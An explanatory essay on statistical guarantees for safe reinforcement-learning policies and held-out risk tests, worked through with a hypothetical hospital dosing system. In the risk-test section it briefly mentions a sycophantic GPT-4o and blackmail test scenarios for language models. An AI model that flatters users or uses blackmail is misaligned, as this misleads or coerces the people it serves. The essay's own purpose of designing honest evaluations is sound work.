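| Policies tried | Chance of a false certificate if all fail 6% of the time | Limit that 50 clean stays support after correction | Clean stays per policy needed for a 5.8% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 5.8% | 50 |
| 5 | 21% | 8.8% | 77 |
| 20 | 60% | 11.3% | 100 |
| 100 | 99% | 14.1% | 127 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 18.0% | 166 |

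The difference between a 5.8% and a 6% failure rate matters little to patients, so the corrected limit is a better measure of the damage. After 20 tries, the developers can honestly claim only "below 11.3%", about twice the figure they advertised. The hospital can work out this weaker guarantee if the developers disclose the 20 tries, but otherwise it can't tell which row of the table applies.

The 60% figure depends on all 20 policies being slightly too dangerous. If some were much safer, a policy that passed would more likely be one of the safer ones. But a guarantee has to cover the bad case too, since the developers don't know which case they are in.

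Developers can get a false certificate even with one policy. Suppose they blame each overdose on a glitch in the simulator and restart the count from zero. A policy that fails in 6% of stays will take about 350 stays, on average, to produce 50 clean ones in a row.

### One candidate and one test

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh designed a method that avoids this problem. The user chooses the lowest acceptable performance and the error δ. The method then works from recorded episodes:

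1. Reserve four-fifths of the episodes for a safety test.
2. Search the remaining fifth for a single candidate policy that should perform well and looks likely to pass the test.
3. Use the reserved episodes to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's performance, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is high enough. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The recorded episodes came from older policies, so the safety test has to reweight them. If the candidate would have been twice as likely as the old policy to take the recorded sequence of actions, that episode counts double. This requires knowing how likely the old policy was to choose each action. An advertiser's computer can log those probabilities, but hospital records don't include them.

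Thomas and colleagues explain the split with an example. If a search considers only two policies and tests both on all the data, each unsafe policy can pass with probability δ, so the total error can reach 2δ. A real search considers far more policies. With the split, developers can search as extensively as they like using the first part of the data, because they test only one policy on the reserved episodes. The guarantee must hold however anyone tunes the hyperparameters, and it can because the tuning never uses the reserved episodes.

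The guarantee also depends on how the bound is calculated. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes three methods. A concentration inequality makes no false assumptions but gives a very conservative bound. A t-test assumes that the average of the reweighted returns follows a normal distribution. A bootstrap estimates the distribution of that average by repeatedly resampling the data. The t-test and the bootstrap can both exceed the promised error rate, so Theocharous and colleagues call them "semi-safe".

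That caution requires more data. In a standard simulation in which a weak car has to get up a hill, the concentration inequality found a safe improvement with 900 episodes, or 400 with a more careful search for the candidate. The bootstrap could confirm improvements with as few as 50 episodes in some experiments. A developer who describes a guarantee should therefore name the bound, since "95% confidence" can rest on a proof or an approximation.

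### Seldonian algorithms

A policy can perform well on average and still cause a particular kind of harm more often. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues extend the method to any harm the user can measure. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version, explains that Asimov's laws of robotics had failed in Seldon's universe and that his problem probably needed probabilistic limits instead.

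A Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the policy it returns. The function g measures harm, and any value above zero is unacceptable. For the dosing policy, g could be the rate of dangerous overdoses minus the highest rate the hospital will accept.

The statistical guarantee applies to the whole procedure that produces a policy from data. If an engineer runs the algorithm, dislikes the result and runs it again with another setting, the engineer's decisions are part of that procedure, and a guarantee for a single run doesn't cover them.

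Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues tried a Seldonian algorithm on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy set how much insulin a patient injected before a meal, and g compared the amount of low blood sugar under the new and old policies. An ordinary algorithm often proposed policies that caused more low blood sugar, even though its objective penalized this. Over 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never proposed one. It could improve on the old policy with one to five months of data. Thomas and colleagues meant the experiment only to illustrate the approach, and they warn that neither algorithm is ready for clinical use.

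UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* explains that the guarantee holds however the algorithm finds its candidate, as long as the search doesn't use the safety data. A poor search just leads to more refusals. The tutorial's own search tended to overestimate how likely candidates were to pass the safety test, so it doubles the width of the confidence interval when it predicts the result. The tutorial calls this a hack, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee because the safety test itself doesn't change.

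### Trying again after a refusal

Developers are most tempted to peek after the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". They still need a policy, and they can't tell from that result whether there was too little data, the candidate policy was poor or the requirement was impossible to meet. The easiest response is to change a setting and rerun everything on the same records.

Suppose the dosing developers get six refusals this way, and their seventh candidate passes. They report the seventh run and its 95% confidence. That figure is wrong by an amount that depends on what they saw during the earlier runs.

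If they learned only that each candidate had failed, the only way to reach the seventh candidate was six failures in a row. The safety data could then affect when the search stopped, but not which candidate came next. In that case, the chance that an unsafe candidate passes in any of the seven runs is at most 7δ, or 35%. If they had planned for seven runs, they could have allowed an error of δ/7 in each and kept the overall guarantee at 95%.

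If they also saw how close each candidate came to passing, or which patients made it fail, 7δ would no longer be a valid limit, and they would need the much wider bounds for adaptive reuse.

UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics* states that after a refusal, the next run must use entirely new data in its safety test. It lists safely reusing data as an open problem and suggests the reusable holdout as one possible approach. New data makes the next run's guarantee valid on its own but doesn't limit the error over the whole series. Each of the 20 policies in the dosing example had its own new stays, and the chance of a false certificate was still 60%. Developers need both new data and a correction for the number of runs.

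The 2015 paper also introduced Daedalus, an algorithm that repeats the search and safety test as new episodes arrive. The paper gave 2δ as the upper limit on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. With δ at 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and guarantees nothing. If the rounds were independent, the limit would be 1 − (1 − δ)^k, or 64% after 20 rounds. But the rounds share training data, and Thomas left open whether the smaller limit holds.

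Daedalus throws away its safety data each time it accepts a policy, but a variant, Daedalus2, reuses it. Old test results can then influence which policy runs next, what data it collects, and so which candidate the algorithm tests later. Thomas and colleagues point out that this is like using the same data both to pick a hypothesis and to test it. They recommend Daedalus2 anyway, because its safety test uses more data every round and they expect the bias to be small.

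In experiments, Daedalus2 wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6% of cases in the car simulation, and never did so in a grid puzzle or a marketing task. But the proof covers Daedalus2 only until the first change of policy. After that, the case for its safety rests on these three experiments. The paper discloses this trade, and it is a reasonable one, but a hospital shouldn't treat the experiments as sufficient evidence of safety, even if an advertiser might.

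### Testing several candidates

Allowing only one candidate is wasteful if the search picks a poor one. Statisticians have found ways to test several and keep the guarantee, as long as the developers follow the rules they set beforehand.

*Learn then Test* (2021) is a framework for choosing settings with a guaranteed limit on risk. In one version, fixed-sequence testing, developers order the settings before anyone sees the test data. For the dosing policy, they might start with the setting closest to what clinicians do, then move toward bolder ones. They test each setting in order at the full error δ, stop at the first failure, and use the last setting that passed.

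The developers don't have to divide δ by the number of settings. They can't return an unsafe setting unless the first truly unsafe one in the order passes, which happens with probability at most δ. In the example with 20 policies that each fail 6% of the time, the chance of a false certificate drops from 60% to 4.5%, because no policy can be certified unless the first one passes. Each policy still needs only 50 clean stays.

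The drawback is that one failure ends the search. If the first policy has a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 39% chance that it fails at least once in 50 stays and the developers get nothing, even if the other 19 policies are excellent. They will want to move it down the list and start again, but then the proof would no longer apply, because the new order would depend on the test results.

Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) test several candidate policies at once in *CSPI-MT*. Each policy treats everyone whose score, such as a patient's estimated risk, exceeds a cutoff. They use a small part of the data to choose promising cutoffs and the rest to test them all together. Policies with neighboring cutoffs treat mostly the same people, so their measured results tend to be too high or too low together. This overlap allows a smaller correction than dividing δ by the number of cutoffs. Cho and colleagues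 call picking a winner with no correction "hypothesis fishing".

The method found safe improvements more often than existing methods did, both on artificial data and on data from a French job-counseling program. But its guarantee is asymptotic, meaning the error rate approaches the promised level as the amount of data grows. With a few dozen patients, the error rate might not be close to that level.

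In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) take the more radical approach of using the whole dataset both to choose policies and to certify them, with no split between search data and test data. Like Thresholdout, their method relies on differential privacy, but it adds random noise to the choice of policies. This lets them correct mainly for the policies on a shortlist, with an extra allowance for how they made it.

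They also have to certify every policy on that shortlist at once. The margin of error grows only slowly as policies are added, as it does with systems fixed before a benchmark test. For one outcome and a δ of 5%, going from one policy to 1,000 widens the main part of the margin by about 74%. That increase can still be too much if the improvements are small and the data is noisy, so a short list helps.

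Cho and colleagues tested this on a technology company's data about which users should get text messages. It found policies that met the safety requirements up to 300% more often than other methods offering the same guarantee. However, both of their methods assume one decision per person, while a dosing policy makes a new one every hour. The noisy choice also protects only against the algorithm's own use of the data, not against an engineer who reads the results and adds a favorite policy to the list.

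Another option is to reduce what developers lose when a policy fails the test. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) train policies that can decline to choose a treatment for some patients and leave the choice to an expert or a safe default. The policy declines where other nearly optimal policies would disagree with the best one. A hospital could then use a new policy for the remaining patients instead of rejecting it altogether, so the policy's developers would have less reason to keep rerunning the test.

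### Certifying the training data

All of these guarantees concern a policy. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, instead certify the recorded episodes that a policy learns from. They consider developers who have no reliable formula for the cost of each action but can judge which of two short clips looks safer, and sometimes whether a whole episode went over the cost limit. The method works like this:

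1. Train a model on the comparisons between clips, and use it to give every recorded episode a safety score.
2. Draw 200 episodes at random and label each one as within or over the cost limit.
3. Select the 15% of episodes with the highest scores, and use the labels to test whether at most a quarter of the selection is unsafe.
4. If it passes, test larger selections in a fixed order, up to the top 70%, and stop at the first failure.
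5. Train a policy to imitate the largest selection that passed.

Steps 3 and 4 are fixed-sequence testing. In the paper's notation, the limit on the unsafe share is α = 0.25 (unrelated to the dosing system's α) and δ is 0.1, so the chance of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe is at most 10%.

Only about 30 of the 200 labeled episodes will be among the top 15%. The selection passes only if at most four of those 30 are unsafe. Four out of 30 is 13%, well below the 25% limit, because the test has to allow for luck. Haroon and Fleming fix the scores and the list of selections before drawing the 200 episodes, so the labels can't influence what is tested.

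In tests on 15 tasks from the DSRL benchmark, the method produced policies that met the cost limit on 12 but issued certificates on only four. On the other 11, it fell back on a cautious selection and reported it as uncertified. The two counts are different kinds of evidence, because checking the cost limit meant running the finished policies in the simulator, while the certificates need only the records and labels.

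Haroon and Fleming then froze every setting and applied the method to five more tasks with different robots. The policies met the cost limit on all five, and the method certified two of them. Five tasks is a small sample, but this is cleaner evidence than the 12 out of 15, because the analysis supporting the method's design had also used nine of the original tasks.

A certificate for the training data doesn't guarantee a safe policy. On a task with a swimming robot, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a limit of 20. Even policies that imitated only safe episodes exceeded the cost limit on three of the 20 tasks.

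To get a guarantee about the policies themselves, Haroon and Fleming had to run them in the simulator. They could then certify the average cost on ten of the original 15 tasks in every training run. A hospital could get the training-data certificate, but not the policy certificate, without exposing any patients. The labels in these experiments came from the benchmark's cost calculation. The proof assumes that the 200 labels are right, but human judges would make mistakes.

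### How to read a certificate

The guarantee limits to 10% the chance that the method issues a certificate *and* the certificate is false. More than 10% of the certificates issued could still be false, and that share is what somebody holding one would want to know.

The difference was extreme on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant. Haroon and Fleming repeated the random draw of labels thousands of times. Fewer than 1% of draws led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were false. The guarantee still held, because far fewer than 10% of draws produced a false certificate. Likewise, in the dosing example, a single policy that fails 6% of the time rarely gets a certificate, but any certificate it gets is false.

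Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting how often the method would issue a certificate for the same data. They show how to estimate this from the 200 labels, then use it to limit the chance that an issued certificate is false:

Pr(false, given a certificate) ≤ δ / Pr(certificate)

On PointGoal1, a navigation task, they calculate that about 65% of draws would lead to a certificate, so at most about 15% of certificates could be false. On HalfCheetah, the running robot, only 23% of draws would lead to one, which raises the limit to about 43%. The real rates may be much lower, but a hospital that learned only that both had passed would probably trust them equally.

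The guarantee also covers only one draw of labels. Haroon and Fleming measured how often the method issued false certificates across 14 tasks and several label counts, and the highest rate was 7.8%. If a developer facing that rate drew 20 new sets of 200 labels, the chance of at least one false certificate would be about 80%. The developer could then publish the 200 labels that passed and leave out the other 3,800.

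## Choosing a policy without going online

To choose a policy from records alone, without running anything in the target environment, developers need *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating how a policy would perform using data that other policies produced. If the imaginary hospital's developers could do this accurately, they could compare twenty values of α on old records and never try the nineteen rejected values on a patient.

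### Three ways to score an untried policy

*Importance weighting* is the reweighting of recorded episodes that Thomas and colleagues used in their safety test. A stay with T doses has the weight

w = [π(a₁)/β(a₁)] × [π(a₂)/β(a₂)] × … × [π(a_T)/β(a_T)]

Here π(a_t) is the candidate's probability of giving the dose recorded at hour t, and β(a_t) is the clinicians' probability of giving it.

Multiplying so many ratios makes the estimate extremely variable. Suppose the candidate always gives one particular dose, and each hour there is a 90% chance that the clinicians gave the same one. Over three days, all 72 doses match with probability 0.9⁷², or about 0.05%. If all 47,144 stays in the dosing records lasted three days, about 24 would match throughout. Each of those would have a weight of nearly 2,000, and the rest would have a weight of zero. If the stays lasted a week, there would almost certainly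 be no match. Developers can cap the weights, but this biases the estimate.

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) avoids the multiplication by learning from single hours instead of whole stays. It trains a neural network, Q(s, a), to estimate the return from giving dose a to a patient in state s and following the candidate policy after that. The network should satisfy

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′))

where r is the reward for that hour, s′ is the patient's next state, and π(s′) is the dose the candidate would give then. If clinicians hardly ever gave that dose in that state, the network has to guess its value, and training copies the guess into the estimates for earlier hours. Guesses that are too high do the most damage, because offline training often produces policies that seek out highly rated doses.

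A third approach is to learn a model that predicts each patient's next state and reward, then run the candidate policy inside it. Errors accumulate here too, since each prediction builds on the last. After two simulated days, the patient may not resemble anyone in the records. More data makes importance-weighted estimates less variable, but it can't fix a model that is too simple to describe how patients respond.

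### Ranking 256 policies

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues tested whether such estimates can pick good hyperparameters. For each of several simulated robot tasks, they trained 256 policies: 64 with behaviour cloning, 128 with CRR and 64 with D4PG, which seeks the highest estimated value and has no rule keeping it near the recorded actions. The policies also differed in network size, learning rate and length of training, so choosing among them partly meant choosing a checkpoint. They scored every policy from the recorded data, then ran each one for 100 episodes to check whether the scores had ranked them correctly.

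Three choices made the ranking more accurate: training policies with a method that stays close to recorded behavior, training a fresh network with FQE instead of reusing the value estimates from the policy's own training, and ranking policies by their estimated value at the start of an episode. With all three, the rank correlation with true returns was above 0.9 on most tasks, where 1 is a perfect order. An alternative statistic, which compares estimates for successful episodes with estimates for all episodes, did worse even though Paine and colleagues had tried several success thresholds for it and kept the best.

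The value estimates from training were too high on every task, especially for D4PG, and most of all when D4PG controlled a simulated humanoid with 56 joints from camera images. On that task, D4PG's policies appeared to be the best but were the worst. FQE greatly reduced the overestimates, but they remained large for D4PG on the humanoid tasks. A hospital can therefore rank cautious policies much more reliably than policies that differ greatly from what its clinicians do, though the latter might offer the largest improvements.

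Some of the good results also assume a little online testing. Paine and colleagues measured the gap between the best of the five top-ranked policies and the best policy overall, and for behaviour cloning and CRR it was often close to zero. But finding the best of those five requires running all five online. For a hospital that can try only one policy, the relevant measure is how well the top-ranked policy does by itself.

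### Tuning the evaluator

FQE has hyperparameters of its own, such as its network size and learning rate. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask, if these methods tune the training, "who tunes their hyperparameters?" A developer who picks FQE's hyperparameters by checking which ones give accurate estimates needs to know the policies' true returns, and therefore needs to go online.

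Fellows and colleagues write that Paine and colleagues tuned FQE online, but Paine and colleagues report that they adapted their FQE program from one for CRR and kept CRR's default settings on every task. They examined only the length of training, which made little difference except on one task, where the estimates for D4PG eventually diverged. The defaults may still carry information from simulators, since the study's robot-arm tasks came from the paper that introduced CRR. Paine and colleagues call tuning FQE an open problem.

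### SOReL and TOReL

Fellows and colleagues try to avoid this regress with two methods that choose all their settings from the records. Both methods learn many models of the environment.

Records leave some uncertainty about how the environment responds to actions. A *posterior* represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution over the possibilities that remain after seeing the data. Nobody can calculate it exactly for large neural networks, so Fellows and colleagues approximate it with an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on the same records from different random starting values. Their predictions are similar where there is plenty of data and tend to differ where there is little.

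To judge the ensemble, they use the *posterior information loss* (PIL), which measures how much the models' predictions differ from the truth, averaged over the posterior. For models that predict a normal distribution, it has two parts:

PIL = E + V

E is the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction, and V is how much the individual networks' predictions differ from that average. Both are scaled by the amount of noise in the environment.

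The first method, SOReL, works like this:

1. Choose the settings for the models and the ensemble that make the PIL small while keeping E and V about equal. If E is much larger than V, the networks agree with each other but are wrong.
2. For each combination of the remaining settings, train a policy to do well across the whole ensemble.
3. Run each policy in the models, and keep the one with the highest median return.
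4. Use that median as a forecast of the policy's real performance, and the spread of returns as a warning of how uncertain the forecast is.

TOReL uses the same procedure to tune other methods, such as IQL and ReBRAC. These methods don't train their policies to handle the uncertainty in the models, so the median can only be used to rank policies, and the forecast itself may be far off.

Fellows and colleagues compared SOReL's forecasts with FQE's on two simulated robots. SOReL's average error was 70 on Hopper and 120 on HalfCheetah, compared with 550 and 470 for FQE. The HalfCheetah figure leaves out the smaller datasets on which E and V were out of balance. Leaving them out seems fair, because a hospital could see the same imbalance in its own records and wait for more data. When SOReL's forecasts were wrong on small datasets, they tended to be too low, which is safer than being too high.

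To test TOReL, they compared it with the bandit search of Jackson and colleagues, which tunes by running policies online. They measured how much online data the bandit needed before its choice was as good as TOReL's. If one sample is a single step, and a step is an hour in intensive care, the results look like this:

| Task | Online samples needed to match TOReL | Equivalent patient time |
|---|---|---|
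| Hammer | 5,000 | 7 months |
| Pen | 7,700 | 11 months |
| HalfCheetah | 16,000 | 1.8 years |
| Hopper | 36,000 | 4.1 years |
| Walker2d | Not matched in the test | – |

All five comparisons tuned ReBRAC, which Fellows and colleagues found to be a particularly good partner for TOReL. TOReL's scores had a strong, statistically significant correlation with true returns on 18 of 28 tuning problems across various methods. On the ten problems where they also tried older evaluators, TOReL's scores correlated this well on six, FQE's on four, and importance weighting's on one. A hospital couldn't tell from these results whether TOReL's scores would track true returns on its own problem. With about 2,000 tuning runs to do, Fellows and colleagues didn't repeat most of them, so some of the differences may be luck.

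SOReL's data was also unusually favorable. Fellows and colleagues collected it themselves to cover a wide range of behavior, whereas a hospital's records mostly contain sensible doses.

They also prove that a small PIL limits how far the policy can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ 2·R_max·√(1 − exp(−PIL/(1 − γ)))

R_max is the largest possible shortfall. With γ at 0.99, the right-hand side is below R_max only if the PIL is below about 0.003, so the bound is uninformative unless the models are extremely accurate. The proof also requires the PIL to be small in the states that *any* policy would reach in the real environment, but developers can measure prediction errors only in states that appear in the records.

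Hidden reasons for treatment are a more serious problem in medicine. Suppose nurses give more sedative to patients who look distressed, but nobody records the distress. Every network in the ensemble could correctly learn from the records that high doses precede bad outcomes, so E and V would both be small. But the forecast for a policy that gives lower doses would still be wrong, because lowering the dose doesn't remove the distress. FQE and importance weighting have the same weakness.

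### When records are enough

Vincent Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, picking the best of several policies is just as hard as measuring how good each one is.

The proof shows that any method for choosing between policies can also be used to measure a policy's value. Suppose policy X has an unknown value between 0 and 100. Someone adds a first step to the problem with two options: take a fixed reward and end the episode, or continue with X. If the method chooses X over a reward of 50, X is worth more than 50, so they raise the reward to 75 and run the method again. About seven such comparisons determine X's value to within a point. A method that could always choose well from a small dataset could therefore also evaluate well from a small dataset, which is impossible in general.

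How large a dataset the worst case requires depends on the number of possible actions, A, the number of steps, H, and the acceptable error, ε. The number of episodes is at least on the order of

A^(H−1) / ε²

With just two possible doses an hour and a stay of 24 hours, A^(H−1) is already about 8.4 million.

Real problems are usually easier than this. FQE can choose well from a reasonable amount of data if its network can represent the true values and no candidate reaches any combination of state and dose vastly more often than the clinicians in the records did. Adding candidates requires little extra data, because the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of their number.

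Vincent Liu and colleagues also propose a selector, IBES, that can be tuned using only the existing records. It picks the policy whose value estimates come closest to satisfying a version of the equation that FQE uses. To measure the mismatch, it trains a second network on targets calculated from the records, so developers can choose that network's size by testing it on records held back from training.

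This removes one round of tuning but needs stronger assumptions. The records must also cover what the best possible policy would do, and at least one candidate's value estimates must be nearly right. Estimates exactly 100 times the true values would rank every dose correctly, but IBES would reject them because they violate the equation badly. On simple control problems, shortlisting ten policies with FQE and then choosing one of them with IBES worked best.

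Neither FQE nor IBES consistently beat picking a policy at random on two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, even though the data came from a standard research dataset that wasn't designed to be difficult. Paine and colleagues' high correlations therefore don't carry over to every benchmark, let alone to a hospital.

### Choosing among evaluators

Pai Liu and colleagues address the regress directly. They assume developers have several value estimates for the same policy, perhaps from FQE with different settings, and want to find the most accurate one.

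When outcomes are partly random, the best FQE estimate may not be the one with the smallest average squared gap between the two sides of FQE's equation across the recorded steps. Suppose a patient's next state is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability, and there is no reward in between. Ignoring the discount, the correct estimate for the current state is 50, but it differs from the next state's value by 50 every time, so it gets a large squared error.

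Their method, LSTD-Tournament, doesn't square the gaps. For the correct estimate, gaps in opposite directions cancel out on average, and they still cancel if each gap is multiplied by any candidate's value for that state and action. The method therefore gives estimate i the loss

max over k of | average of Q_k(s, a) · [Q_i(s, a) − r − γ·Q_i(s′, π(s′))] |

and picks the estimate with the smallest loss. There is no further network to train, so there is very little left to tune.

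The guarantee assumes that one of the candidates is correct. Pai Liu and colleagues tested the method on 15 versions of Hopper with different gravity and 15 with different amounts of noise, using 3,200 recorded steps to work out which version would best predict a policy's return. LSTD-Tournament was reliable throughout, while rivals that sometimes beat it failed badly in other conditions. When the researchers removed the true version from the list, every method's errors grew as the remaining versions became less realistic. A hospital's list will never contain a perfect model of its patients, so the results without the true version are the ones that apply to it.

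*No More Pesky Hyperparameters* (Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that needs less from the records. It uses a learned model to choose only the hyperparameters for a system that will keep learning after deployment. The model can be fairly crude because the system can correct its policy later. This might suit a water treatment plant, the paper's example, but in a hospital the system would learn those corrections from mistakes made on patients.

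### Ranking bus policies

The Chengdu bus study, *From Observation to Intervention*, includes an applied example of offline selection. After tuning their main results in the simulator, the researchers tried to find good settings without it. They ranked policies by the average value estimate at the end of training and did not retrain it through FQE, although Paine and colleagues had found estimates without this retraining less accurate.

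To validate the rule, they ran every policy for 100 simulated mornings. The rank correlation between estimated and actual returns was 0.67. The policies fell into two groups, one that had learned almost nothing useful and one that worked well, and much of the correlation probably comes from telling these groups apart. The rule is therefore useful for keeping bad policies off the road, but less useful for choosing among the good ones.

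The five top-ranked policies had variations of 125, 111, 117, 98 and 113 seconds in the gaps between buses. If the paper lists them in rank order, a company that trusted the ranking alone would have got the least regular service of the five. (It would also have held buses at stops for the shortest time, so this policy wasn't worse in every way.)

The same simulator produced both the training records and the returns used to check the rule. The researchers fitted it to real bus data, but a real route could still differ in ways that affect the ranking. The rule worked on one simulated route, which is a good reason to try it on a real one with supervision.

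### A tuner designed with simulator scores

A tuner can stay offline when a hospital uses it even though its inventors designed it by watching simulator scores. SOReL was partly designed this way. Fellows and colleagues considered summarizing the returns across the ensemble by their mean, median, maximum or minimum. They chose the median partly because a few extreme models can't distort it, and partly because it matched true returns well in their experiments, which they could learn only by running policies in simulators. Paine and colleagues relied on simulators more, since they found all three of their recommended choices by comparing rankings with true returns.

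The claim about the procedure can still hold. A value of α published for walking robots is no use to a hospital, but the hospital can find its own by applying the rule "take the highest median" to its records, without testing policies on patients.

Picking the best of the four summaries slightly weakens the performance claim. If the summaries were equally good and their measured accuracies varied independently by chance, the best would look better than it was by about one standard error. This selection is much weaker than ordinary online tuning, because choosing one summary for all tasks has four possible outcomes, while choosing the best of 256 policies separately on ten tasks has about 10²⁴. A single rule is therefore far less able to fit the quirks of each simulator.

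That count includes only the alternatives that Fellows and colleagues mention. They may have revised the design many times before publishing, and readers would need to know how often and on which tasks. In TOReL's comparison with older evaluators, the list of candidate settings also came from Jackson and colleagues, who had evaluated their methods in the same family of simulators. TOReL chose from that list offline, but a hospital with an unfamiliar problem would have to write its own list.

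The bigger risk is that the tuner's design is suited to features the simulators share. They record everything that matters about the robot's state, and researchers can generate as much varied data as they like. A tuner refined under those conditions could fail on patient records for reasons that simulator scores would not reveal. Its inventors could check for this by freezing the design and testing it on different kinds of problems, where the data covers a narrow range of cases and some causes are unrecorded.

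Even that check requires someone to measure true returns. Paine and colleagues worked only in simulation because measuring many policies on physical systems is difficult, and measuring them on patients would be harder still. A hospital can choose its policy without going online, but the evidence that its selection method works will have come from online tests run by others.

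## Keeping a final risk test separate from development

A hospital that chooses a dosing policy using only its existing records still has to find out how dangerous that policy is. It needs a *held-out risk test*, which is a safety test whose results were not used to make any choice about the system being tested.

Tests usually leak into development because somebody sees a result and acts on it. A protocol therefore has to control who learns what and when, which is harder than hiding the test data.

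### The protocol

1. Before development starts, the developers write down the claim, including the harm it covers, the limit, the confidence level and the setting. For example: "On general intensive-care wards, the policy causes a dangerous overdose in fewer than 1% of stays, with 95% confidence."
2. They set aside whole environments for the final test, such as entire hospitals or simulators, as well as individual records.
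3. They log every online evaluation, including the ones they abandon. Each entry gives the date, the version, the test, who saw the results and in how much detail, and what changed afterwards.
4. They freeze the system, the grading rules and the definition of an invalid run.
5. Someone outside the development team runs the test once.
6. The developers publish the result and the log together, even if the system fails.

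The definition of harm is the most important part of the claim to write down in advance. Developers who define "dangerous overdose" after reading about the overdoses can choose a definition that excludes most of them.

Reserving whole environments for the final test matters because a policy can do well on new patients from the ward where its developers tuned it and badly elsewhere. But results from a few environments are weak evidence. Suppose the developers reserve three hospitals at random and the policy is safe at all of them. They can then say with 95% confidence only that it would be unsafe at fewer than 63% of similar hospitals, because a policy that was unsafe at 63% would still have about a 5% chance of being safe at all three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). To get that figure below 10%, they would need to test 29 hospitals and find the policy safe at every one. Most developers will have only a few,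 so they should name the hospitals they tested and claim little about the rest.

For a language model, an environment could be a family of scenarios with its own author, tools and fictional company. Ten rewordings of one blackmail scenario belong in the same environment, because otherwise developers could tune on nine of them and count the tenth as new.

Freezing has to cover everything that affects behavior, including safety filters and standing instructions. OpenAI's first repair to the sycophantic GPT-4o was a change to its standing instructions. Developers can show that nothing changed by publishing a *hash* of the files, a short code that changes if even one character of a file is altered. Anyone with the files can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

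Since records can't show what untried doses would have done, a dosing policy needs its final test in a simulator or on a ward. A test in a simulator that nobody used during development supports a claim only about that simulator. A supervised trial shows how the policy performs on the ward, but it exposes patients to a possibly dangerous policy. It makes sense to use the simulator first, then run a small trial in which doctors can overrule the policy. Such a trial measures the policy and the doctors together, so its result wouldn't apply to a ward that let the policy act alone.

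### How many clean runs a test needs

Suppose the developers want to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and they will accept only a perfect score. The earlier calculation for 50 clean stays also works in reverse, giving the number of independent runs, n, that they need:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

They need 299 clean runs. If they want to be able to try again after a failure, they should reserve several tests at the start and divide the 5% among them. With three tests, each gets an error allowance of 1.67% and needs 408 clean runs:

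| Reserved tests | Error allowance for each | Clean runs needed to pass one | Runs to reserve in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 | 299 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 368 | 736 |
| 3 | 1.67% | 408 | 1,224 |
| 5 | 1% | 459 | 2,295 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 528 | 5,280 |

The system has to pass only one of the reserved tests. Each test is new to the system, so the 95% confidence holds even if the developers study every earlier failure in detail and redesign the system in response.

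The extra tests also make a safe system less likely to be rejected by chance. A policy that fails once in 1,000 stays has a tenth of the allowed failure rate, but only a 74% chance of completing 299 stays without a failure. With three reserved tests of 408 stays each, it has a 96% chance of passing at least one, even if the developers change nothing between tests.

Another option is a single larger test of 473 runs that allows one failure. The same policy would pass that test 92% of the time. This option needs far fewer reserved runs, but the developers get no second test if they have to repair something. They also have to choose it before the test starts, since deciding to allow one failure after seeing one would invalidate the test.

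### After a failure

When a system fails a risk test, the developers will want to see what went wrong, fix it and run the test again. But the test may have revealed only some of the faults.

Suppose a policy causes an overdose in 2% of stays, for twenty unrelated reasons that each affect 1 stay in 1,000. A test of 408 stays will turn up about eight overdoses with about seven different causes. The developers fix all seven and repeat the test on the same 408 stays. The policy now gets a perfect score, but the thirteen causes that never came up still produce overdoses in about 1.3% of stays, which is over the limit. A fresh test of 408 stays would catch this more than 99% of the time.

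Once developers act on a test's result, the test becomes development data. They should keep using it to check that old faults haven't returned, but they need an unused one to support the safety claim. They should reserve all the tests at the start and divide the scenarios among them at random. Otherwise, they might write an easier second test after failing the first.

A custodian (whoever keeps and runs the test) could keep a test useful for longer by revealing only whether the system passed, or by using a reusable holdout. But developers can't easily repair a fault if they don't know what it is.

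Sometimes the test itself is at fault. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI can get advance permission for changes listed in a plan. In the December 2024 version, FDA recommends that if a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not make the change. The manufacturer may test again if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan.

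Excluding a run seems fair if a server crashed halfway through it. But a manufacturer with an expensive failure has a strong incentive to blame something outside the system, like the developers who blamed every overdose on a simulator glitch. It would be safer for the custodian to decide which runs are invalid, using rules fixed beforehand and, where possible, without knowing whether the system failed in them.

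The developers might also settle for a weaker claim. If 299 runs are their only test and one run fails, they can still say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1.6%. With two failures, the upper bound is about 2.1%. The hospital may accept that, especially if its current practice is worse.

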